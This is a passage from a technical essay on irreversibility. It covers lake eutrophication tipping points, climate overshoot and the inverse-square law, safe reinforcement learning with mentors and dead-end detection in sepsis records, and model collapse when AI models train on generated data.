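
Mäler and colleagues show that cutting the inflow cannot by itself reverse a flip if b is 0.5 or less. Between 0.5 and about 0.65 there is hysteresis, and above that the phosphorus follows the inflow smoothly in both directions. They also weigh farming against clean water. For a lake with b = 0.6 and a fairly high value on clean water, the best steady inflow is 0.1, only 2% below the level at which the lake flips. If two communities share the lake and each looks after its own interests, they may settle at a total inflow of 0.21, with turbid water. If they then agree to cooperate, they must keep the inflow below 0.090 until the lake clears before they can move to 0.1.

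### Three meanings of "tipping point"

People use "tipping point" to mean a threshold in the input, a threshold in the state, or the point of no return, and in the lake these are different numbers.

| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Input: steady inflow above which a clear lake flips | 0.042 | 0.102 |
| State: phosphorus above which the lake turns or stays turbid, if the inflow is held steady | 0.36 at an inflow of 0.03 | 0.5 at an inflow of 0.1 |
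| Point of no return: phosphorus above which no inflow policy clears the lake | 0.5 | none |

The threshold in the lake's state depends on the inflow, because a cleaner inflow lets the lake recover from a worse condition. The point of no return is the threshold when the corrector does everything possible. A United Nations science brief of June 2026 instead defines tipping points in terms of the input, as critical limits in human pressures such as emissions and deforestation, according to PIK's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026). Passing such a limit does not by itself make the change irreversible.

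The lake with b = 0.4 can receive more than its sustainable inflow for a while and still recover. Suppose it is resting at x = 0.1, with an inflow of 0.03, when the inflow jumps to 0.1, more than twice what it can sustain. After 5.9 time units, x reaches 0.5, the level above which phosphorus keeps rising even with no inflow. If people stop the inflow after 5 units, x has reached 0.42, and it falls back to 0.1 in a little under 10 units. If they stop it after 6 units, x has reached 0.51 and continues to rise. It stays below the water-quality standard of 1 for about another 15 units, during which a monitoring programme that checks only that standard would report success.

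Few farming regions can stop their runoff at once. If the inflow can fall by only 0.02 per time unit, ending it takes five units, during which phosphorus keeps arriving. The reduction then has to start before x passes about 0.32, which moves the deadline from 5.9 time units to about 3.6. The slower reduction alone cuts the time available to act by nearly two-fifths.

A lake may show warning signs before it crosses the threshold. According to a project summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency, Carpenter and Brock showed that the phosphorus level fluctuates more as a lake approaches the threshold, and that managers could use this signal to cut the inflow in time. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six such signals on a lake model and found that rapid fluctuations gave the best advance warning. Whether the warning comes early enough depends partly on how quickly the lake responds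 to a change in management.

### How permanent is permanent?

Perhaps no real lake is irreversible in the strict sense of the model. Estimates of b vary widely between lakes, and the Resilience Alliance classes Danish shallow lakes, for instance, as reversible with hysteresis. The equation also treats the sediment as a store that never runs out. The 2021 survey describes a fuller model by Carpenter, in which the sediment has its own phosphorus balance and slowly loses some phosphorus to burial. Once the inflow stops in that model, the total phosphorus in water and sediment can only fall, through burial and outflow, so the lake must eventually clear whatever the value of b.

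Eventual recovery may be no use to anybody living beside the lake. Soils also hold phosphorus, which can keep running off into the water long after farmers stop adding more. A University of Wisconsin–Madison press release on Carpenter's research is titled *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* ("eutrophic" means overloaded with nutrients). For most purposes it makes sense to call a state unrecoverable if recovery would take longer than people can wait, but then the definition has to include the waiting time.

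### Resilience as the cost of return

*The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) bases its definition on viability theory. The state of its model lake is described by two variables, the amount of phosphorus in the water and the rate at which more flows in. The control is how fast this inflow changes, which is limited because farms and habits take time to change. As in the earlier lake example, the water must stay clear and farming must stay profitable.

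Part of the kernel's edge is a path along which the inflow is falling as fast as it can. A manager who reaches this part of the edge must cut at the maximum rate to stay in the kernel. Raising that maximum enlarges the kernel because a faster reduction can start later, as in the example above.

Martin measures the cost of returning to the kernel, most simply as the time the system spends violating its constraints under the best policy. This cost is zero inside the kernel, finite where the lake can recover within the chosen horizon (50 time units in the computed examples), and infinite where it cannot. Resilience is the inverse of the cost after the worst disturbance the manager expects.

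Suppose the only constraint is x ≤ 1 and people can stop the inflow at once. In the lake with b = 0.6, a spill that takes x to 1.5 leaves the water turbid for 3.6 time units, and one that takes it to 2 leaves it turbid for 5.4. In the lake with b = 0.4, the measure has no intermediate values. From x = 0.3, a sudden addition of 0.19 causes no turbidity because the lake never leaves the kernel, but after an addition of 0.21 the lake eventually becomes turbid and never recovers. A manager who had seen only the smaller spills could reasonably conclude that this lake was resilient.

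Martin also tries a second cost function, which allows farms to run at a loss for a time and counts that loss alongside the turbid water. The best policy then cuts the inflow below the profitable level and raises it again once the lake is clear. The cut is deeper when the cost function gives turbid water more weight. Later studies add uncertainty. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* replaces the cost with the highest achievable probability that the lake reaches, within a given time, a state it is then likely to keep.

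### Overshooting a climate threshold

How long a system can stay beyond a threshold now matters for the climate. According to Mogensen's *U.N. admits exceeding 1.5-degree-Celsius global warming target is 'unavoidable'*, a United Nations report of September 2026 calls warming of more than 1.5 °C unavoidable and projects a peak of 1.8 °C even in an optimistic scenario. Warming corresponds to the lake's inflow, and the condition of an ice sheet or a coral reef to x.

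Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive a rule for small, slow overshoots. Let R be the furthest that the input goes beyond its threshold and t the time it spends there. The system escapes tipping if

R × t² < C,

where C depends on how the system behaves near the threshold. An overshoot that lasts twice as long must stay within a quarter of the height. One that goes twice as high must be about 29% shorter. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds the same relation for shallow overshoots but a different one for larger ones.

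The main recent review, *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026), seems to have the inverse-square law backwards in its worked example. It states that doubling the peak requires a quarter of the duration, so 100 years at 0.1 °C beyond a threshold would carry the same risk as 25 years at 0.2 °C. Under the law, the 25 years should be 71. The lake with b = 0.4 gives a rough check. Starting at its threshold, x = 0.22, it can take an excess inflow of 0.01 for 14.5 time units before x reaches 0.5, and an excess of 0.02 for 9. The second duration is 62% of the first, which is closer to the law's 71% than to the review's 25%. Norman Steinert, a co-author, told CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, that limiting the duration is arguably even more important than limiting the peak, which agrees with the law but not with the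 example.

The review's broader finding, that slow systems tolerate overshoot better than fast ones, does not depend on the mistaken example. Its central estimates are that warm-water coral reefs have a threshold of 1.2 °C and take ten years to collapse, while the Greenland ice sheet has a threshold of 1.5 °C and takes 10,000 years. A few decades above these thresholds may therefore be long enough for the reefs to collapse, but not the ice sheet. If warming peaks at 2 °C and stays there, the review finds it about as likely as not that five of the systems it covers will tip. If warming returns to 1.5 °C within a century, the number falls to three. These counts use the same theory as the mistaken example, and it is unclear whether the mistake affects them. They also depend on very uncertain thresholds, with a range of 0.8 to 3 °C for Greenland.

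Interactions between systems could make an overshoot more dangerous. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) reports results from a simplified network model in which one system's collapse lowers the thresholds of others. In the model, temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%, even where temperatures later returned to the Paris range. In some models of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a fast overshoot is more dangerous than a slow one, so the inverse-square law is unreliable there.

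Nobody can yet measure how much of the allowance remains. The 2026 review notes that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, but that no comparable test shows, before the shift begins, that a system has crossed one.

### Adding a control

The lake with b = 0.4 was unrecoverable above 0.5 only because inflow was the sole control. A chapter from the National Academies Press describes more than 25 ways of restoring lakes, including methods other than reducing inflow, such as dredging to remove built-up nutrients.

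One option is to remove phosphorus from the water quickly. From the turbid resting point at 2, people would have to remove more than three-quarters of it. Removing 70% leaves x at 0.6, and the lake returns to the turbid state even without inflow. Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur, in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, suggest a similar "shock therapy" for lakes dominated by algae that thrive in dim water and also make it dim. In their theory, temporarily flushing the lake can work where cutting nutrients does not.

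Treating the sediment reduces the recycling term instead. This can be modelled by multiplying the term by k, which is 1 before treatment. With b = 0.4 and no inflow, the turbid resting point exists only if k is at least 0.8, so a treatment that cuts recycling by more than a fifth makes every state recoverable. A 30% cut brings the phosphorus down from 2 to 0.5 in about 20 time units. The treatment can wear off soon afterwards, because the lake is back in the basin where it clears without help.

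A new control has to act on the right part of the system. Mäler and colleagues suggest that releasing a certain type of fish could restore an irreversible lake by changing b. But *Lake restoration in terms of ecological resilience* (Amemiya, Enomoto and colleagues, 2005) simulated removing fish that eat the animals that graze on algae, and the lake stayed turbid. In the simulations, the most effective way to clear it was to remove algae and dead organic matter directly. The National Academies chapter notes that adding chemicals is affordable only for small and medium-sized lakes, so a large lake may be unable to recover from a condition that a small one could.

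## A learning agent that cannot start again

The calculations for the aircraft and the lake start from a model of how the system changes. A learning agent has to build its own model, usually by trying actions and seeing what happens. If some actions are irreversible, it may find out which ones only by taking them.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this difficulty to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and the agent cannot tell which is which.

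Suppose a learner picks the left-hand action with probability p. If that action leads to Hell, the learner goes there with probability p. If the right-hand action leads there instead, the probability is 1 − p. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no learner can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell. Greater intelligence would not help, because the learner has no evidence to reason from, and feedback arrives only after the one decision that affects the outcome.

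Learning theorists measure a learner's errors by its *regret*, the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so its average regret per step falls towards zero. In Heaven or Hell, with rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong choice adds T − 1 to the regret. The expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one of the two worlds, so the average there does not fall towards zero. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that such traps rule out slow-growing regret even if the learner has only finitely many possible environments to consider.

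Most theory avoids the problem by assumption. Some work assumes that the agent returns to the start after each attempt, as in a video game. Other work assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which makes every state recoverable. Kosoy observes that most methods with guarantees therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Accepting fatal mistakes is reasonable in a simulator, but not for a surgical robot learning on patients.

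A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best possible performance from its present state. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so an agent there has no further regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a standard definition of long-run optimality uses this comparison. They also prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever. An agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything, because in some environments the best action earns its reward only on a later attempt. A small fixed risk per attempt then makes eventual destruction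 certain, as with the repeated faults in the Markov chain.

The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other is sometimes necessary. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies a system whose state changes with each decision about who gets a limited resource. It proves that no algorithm can guarantee slow-growing regret in general unless the best policy keeps all the states it uses within reach of one another. Even then, a learner that does not know which states to aim for can face regret proportional to T − 1, as in Heaven or Hell.

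### Being able to return home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) was an early attempt to do without the assumption. It defines a way of exploring as δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with probability at least δ. This is like requiring the agent to stay in a recoverable region with home as the target, except that the definition requires a minimum probability of return instead of a guarantee.

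They considered three simpler definitions and found a counterexample to each. One was a list of safe states and actions, which fails because an action with a 10% risk may be acceptable once, but repeating it 20 times raises the risk to 88%. Another required only that a way home exist. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent may still go the wrong way if the route home is up in one possible world and left in another.

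The remaining mistake is to plan with an average of the possible worlds. For example, a door may be either always locked or never locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has a 50% chance of opening it, so ten pushes would almost certainly open it. In reality, the chance that the door will open is 50%, however often the agent pushes.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. They used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition rules out every unsafe policy, but also some safe ones.

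They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. It had a rough map from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately before driving there. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps.

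| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than the restricted ones. A rover that planned with the averaged model did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with a nominal safety level of 98%. No policy met a 100% requirement. Restricted rovers that accepted more risk learned much more, but the table measures only what each rover learned. A space agency might reasonably reject a 30% risk of losing the rover, even for nearly five times as much information.

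### Asking a mentor

The rover could avoid some traps because it could see them from a distance. An agent that can't see them needs information from someone who already knows where they are. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that may ask a mentor what to do before it acts. Every action has some chance of causing catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

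They prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as T grows. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. If each adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

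An agent can avoid this result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A common measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than c", with c unknown, has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c makes a car brake for a far obstacle but not for a near one. In the impossibility proof, the mentor may follow any pattern across the sections, so the VC dimension grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are partly random, so that an opponent cannot choose them exactly. If an opponent can, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter measure.

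Both results also require *local generalization*, which means that if the mentor's action is safe in one state, taking it in another state at distance s adds at most L × s to the risk, for some constant L.

The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, and ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world with irreversible actions. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that an agent can. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a method for one problem into a method for a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps and a state described by one number between 0 and 1, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

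- *From constant to occasional feedback.* A standard algorithm that sees the mentor's choice after every step makes only a few mistakes. If it sees the choice in a random sample of about 32,000 steps, it makes about 32 times as many.
- *From few mistakes to cheap ones.* The agent follows this algorithm only if the present state is within 0.001 of one where the mentor chose the action that the algorithm now proposes. Otherwise it asks. Each mistake then adds at most about 0.001 to the risk, and 32 mistakes add about 0.03.
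- *From safety to reward.* An agent that can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor in every such problem also tends to reach states almost as good as the mentor's. Its regret is at most about T times the added risk, or 32,000.

With n numbers describing the state, both the questions and the regret grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a million steps | 32,000 (3%) | 530,000 (53%) |
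| Questions in a trillion steps | 1 billion (0.1%) | 285 billion (28%) |
| Steps before questions fall to a tenth of the total | 10,000 | 10²² |

The number of questions rises because the agent needs examples throughout the space of possible states. With n = 10 and a million steps, the formula has the agent treat states as familiar at a distance of 0.28, and the agent still asks more than half the time. The bound on added risk is also about 0.53, which offers little assurance. Describing an AI system's situation usually takes far more than ten numbers. The paper concludes that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggests that supplying a set of examples in advance could improve the bounds considerably.

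The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) judges unfamiliarity without a measure of distance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and potentially much to lose from anything new. If its predicted value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random moments to explore, so the agent can learn strategies it would be too cautious to try.

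Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. They also prove that when the agent is optimising on its own, it never triggers an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has triggered it first. The share of steps that mentors control tends to zero, but slowly. At step one million, the proposed schedule gives a 1% chance per step of starting a random period of mentor control. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in charge about 70% of the time. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

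### When the mentor is wrong

The 2024 and 2025 theorems compare the agent's performance with the mentor's. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that matches the mentor has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

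Having several mentors does not necessarily make the agent safer. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent learns to match the best of them, but the safety guarantee no longer covers a dangerous event once any mentor has caused it. The random exploration also puts each mentor, including the most reckless, in charge from time to time.

An agent can cope more easily with a mentor who is safe but mediocre. Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its adviser, provided that the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) goes further and describes a learner that corrects an expert's wrong answers, with regret that grows only slightly faster than the square root of T. But in that setting the learner can lose only a limited amount in each round, so a bad correction cannot ruin everything that follows.

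Similar-looking states that differ in risk are harder to deal with because the agent has no signal that it should ask for help. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes could wrongly apply what it had learned about one spot to the other. They argue that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent does not need that description, but it does need a perfect measure of how far the present state is from earlier ones, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem.

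The theorems account for this difficulty through the constant L, which limits how quickly risk can change between states. In the one-number example, if the risk rises by 0.5 between two states 0.001 apart, L is at least 500. This raises the bound on the added risk from 0.03 to about 16, which is too high to rule anything out. The 2024 paper shows that without any such limit, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a simple class of policies and random situations.

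The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. Moldovan and Abbeel put the communication delay for a Mars rover at 16.6 minutes, in which it could drive about 20 metres. A mentor on Earth who knew exactly where a crater was could still warn the rover too late. The rover could stop and wait for an answer only if it was in a state where stopping is safe.

### Dead ends in hospital records

An agent can also learn from fatal mistakes that others have already made. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, and a *rescue state* as one from which some sequence of treatments is certain to lead to recovery.

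They trained one neural network on a reward of −1 for death and another on a reward of +1 for recovery, with no discount for later outcomes. If the first network were exact, its value for a treatment would be the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. A value of −1 for every treatment would therefore identify a dead end. The value also gives a limit on how often a doctor should choose a risky treatment. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, the doctor should choose it at most 20% of the time. Applying this rule requires much less knowledge than finding the best treatment.

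The data covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Treatment was divided into four-hour steps, each with one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Fatemi and colleagues tested the networks on a fifth of the patients. For those who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

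These figures suggest that the flags identify danger, but they don't establish that the patients were beyond help. A red flag requires an estimated risk of death of only 25% or more under a typical treatment, whereas a true dead end requires 100%. Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one overall, so even a small percentage of them is a meaningful number of people. In the test group, about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived had a long-lasting red flag. Roughly one in eight patients with such a flag therefore recovered, which means they had not reached a dead end.

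The records also make cause and effect hard to separate. *medR* (2026), which tests ways of learning from intensive-care data, warns that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Some recorded deaths also followed a decision to stop treatment, so a state may look hopeless partly because doctors had judged it hopeless. Using the flags to withhold care could add more such deaths to the records. Fatemi and colleagues warn against that use and say the flags should prompt immediate attention. They had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked doctors to review the treatments it would avoid.

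In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimate the whole range of outcomes instead of the average and base their warnings on the worst part of it. Their warnings came 10 hours earlier on average, and detection improved by 20%. Doctors can choose how much of the range counts as the worst part, so an earlier warning partly reflects a more cautious setting. The extra caution may well be worthwhile, since a warning after the dead end is useless to the patient. Researchers have begun to compute similar warnings from AI agents' logs, which the section on safety filters discusses.

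### Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

A common training method called *entropy regularization* may also keep agents away from the edge of the viability kernel. It gives the agent extra reward for choosing actions less predictably. Its original purpose was to encourage exploration. The size of the bonus depends on a setting called the *temperature*.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) explain in *Viability of Future Actions* why an entropy bonus should affect safety. In a state where m actions keep the system viable, the entropy of a safe agent's policy is at most ln m. The maximum is 1.39 with four such actions, 1.10 with three, and zero with one. An agent trained to collect the bonus over a long time therefore prefers states with many viable actions and avoids those that lead to few. In a small grid world with a cliff, agents trained at higher temperatures took a longer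 path, further from the edge.

This reasoning assumes that the agent already avoids unviable actions. In practice, it learns to avoid them from a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the agent's most likely action safe in every viable state. The agent still has a small chance of choosing an unsafe action, so they suggest always taking the most likely action after training. The required penalty can grow exponentially with the number of steps between leaving the kernel and failing. If an agent discounts each further step by 10%, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its size, so it must be almost 200 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Raising the temperature without raising the penalty can also make the agent less safe.

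They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that, like the broomstick, had to be balanced upright with limited force. The reward favoured a lean of 40 degrees, from which the pendulum could not recover, and it failed at 90 degrees. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood more random interference with their actions. Experiments showed this robustness, but they don't guarantee that an agent will withstand a given amount of interference.

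The agents also learned about failure from penalties in a simulator, where they could start again, so the method does not solve Heaven or Hell. In another test, with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, higher temperatures again made the agent more robust but slower. Some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

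## Models trained on their own output

A series of AI models can fall into a trap by chance alone, without an agent taking a wrong action, if each model learns from text or images that the previous one generated. Rare material tends to disappear first, and a long enough series can end with a model that produces only one thing. Researchers call this *model collapse*. It matters because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where generated text is now common. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out appear to be at least partly written by AI.

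### One hundred samples per generation

Suppose a model produces items, such as words, each with its own frequency. Its successor learns from a sample of 100 items and copies the frequencies in the sample exactly. An item with a frequency of 1% is missing from the sample with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the item is missing, the successor gives it a frequency of zero, so it cannot appear in any later sample. A larger sample is less likely to miss that item, but a rarer item that should appear once on average still has about a 37% chance of being missed.

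Let H be the probability that two items drawn from a model are different, which is a simple measure of its diversity. Two draws from the successor trace back to the same one of the 100 samples with probability 1/100, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the previous model. On average, therefore,

H(next generation) = 0.99 × H(this generation),

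and diversity halves in about 69 generations.

This average barely reflects the loss of rare items. If a model starts with 100 equally common items, H falls only from 0.99 to about 0.90 in ten generations, while the number of items falls to about 16.

The process ends when all 100 samples are the same. That state is absorbing because a model trained on only one item can produce only that item. If two items start out equally common, one disappears after about 139 generations on average (2 × 100 × ln 2). *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that an item's chance of being the one that survives equals its original frequency. An item that starts at 1% therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing, even though the sampling doesn't favor other items. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) notes that geneticists use the same mathematics, the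 Wright–Fisher model, to describe how gene variants disappear from small populations.

The calculation can still predict the behavior of real networks, even though they don't copy frequencies exactly. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states and was then retrained on its own predictions. The paper compares the time until the first state vanished with the time predicted from sampling alone, and concludes that sampling was the main cause of the loss.

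Total collapse is much slower than the loss of rare items, which can disappear in one generation. *Position*, a critique of the research on model collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), puts the expected time to total collapse at the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution, up to a constant. This is right when the data contain two distinct items, but too long when they contain many. If we trace all 100 samples back through the samples they were copied from, they lead to a single ancestor after about 200 generations on average. The expected time therefore cannot be more than about twice the sample size, however varied the original data. The paper's practical conclusion still holds, because it cites an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of available text, and with samples that large nobody will ever train enough models to reach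 total collapse.

### The Nature experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. The model then read each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole series five times.

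The models were scored by their *perplexity* on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated data alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. The two results are not fully comparable, because the models that received original data trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

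Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, as expected from the sampling calculation, but they also generated text that the first model would never have produced. Lost samples cannot explain this second change, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to errors that each model makes in fitting its data and that the next model then learns.

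The researchers call the resulting defects irreversible, which is true as long as the series is trained only on its own output. But the researchers still had wikitext2, and could have obtained a model without these defects at any time by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on it.

### Adding instead of replacing

In most early experiments, generated data replaced the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues object that people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to all earlier data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For every model, the error on test stories rose with each generation when data was replaced,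 but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself generated. Keeping that original dataset in the training pool still protected the later models.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, then after n generations the error is

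- n, if each generation's data replaces the last;
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulates.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations the squared errors are 100 and 1.63. They differ because the nth generation makes up only 1/n of an accumulated dataset, so its noise adds 1/n² to the squared error.

The same sum appears in the sampling example. If each generation adds 100 samples to the pool and nobody discards any, expected diversity never falls by more than about 1.6%, however many generations follow. Any item in the first sample stays in the pool permanently, but an item the first sample missed is still lost.

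Accumulating data preserves some features better than others. In a test with images of faces, the models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. Their error also kept rising slowly.

### How much fresh data is enough

Fresh data from the original source can bring back an item that has vanished, so no state is absorbing any more. In the example with 100 equally common items, suppose each sample has a 1% chance of coming from the original source instead of the previous model. Then the average H settles at about 0.66 instead of falling to zero. With a 10% chance, it settles at about 0.94, close to the original 0.99.

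Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a sharper result for bell-curve (Gaussian) data that accumulates. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated samples, and the model cannot tell which is which. Its estimates converge on the truth if and only if

the sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool) is infinite.

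Any fixed share of real data above zero meets this condition. If batches stay the same size, the share can also shrink over time. Shrinking like 1/ln t, where t is the round number, is slow enough (about 14% in round 1,000), but shrinking like 1/√t is too fast (about 3% in round 1,000). With no fresh real data, the squared error of the estimated average stays between one and two times what it was after the first real sample.

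However, convergence can be extremely slow. Once the model generates more than half of each batch, the amount of data needed to halve the squared error rises steeply.

| Generated share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

When 99% of the training data is generated, the model recovers in theory but stays wrong in practice. If the Pew figure reflects what developers collect, less than half of web text may still be generated, although Pew measured the share of pages with signs of AI authorship, which may differ from the share of generated text. Turgeman and Tirer also trained image models this way. The results mostly followed the theory, but when the generated share was large, the models eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

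*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more demanding condition. It allows for persistent training errors and for sampling settings that distort a model's output frequencies, neither of which Turgeman and Tirer include. To keep the error under control as the number of possible outputs, n, grows, its guarantee requires the ratio of human to generated data to grow slightly faster than n^2.5. An earlier analysis had suggested that growth in proportion to n might be enough. Constants aside, 1,000 possible outputs would require more than 30 million human samples for each generated one. Meeting this condition ensures stability, but a model that falls short of it won't necessarily collapse.

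Other results seem to contradict each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that keeping even 1% real data makes a difference, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over the word "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

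The definition that matters most for irreversibility is probably the loss of rare material, which fresh data prevents less well than the averages suggest. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small image models for six rounds on mixtures of fresh real images and the previous model's output, some of it altered by random noise. In one case, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The total held up because other images had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags. In a simpler two-dimensional test, 40 of the 128 examples in each round were real, and a rare group made up 5% of the real data. The core of that group ended below half its proper share in about 26% of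 runs, and in 52% when the same amount of noise was concentrated in a quarter of the generated examples. A series of models can recover from such a loss while real data keeps arriving, but a developer who counts only the images labelled as bags would see no reason to act.

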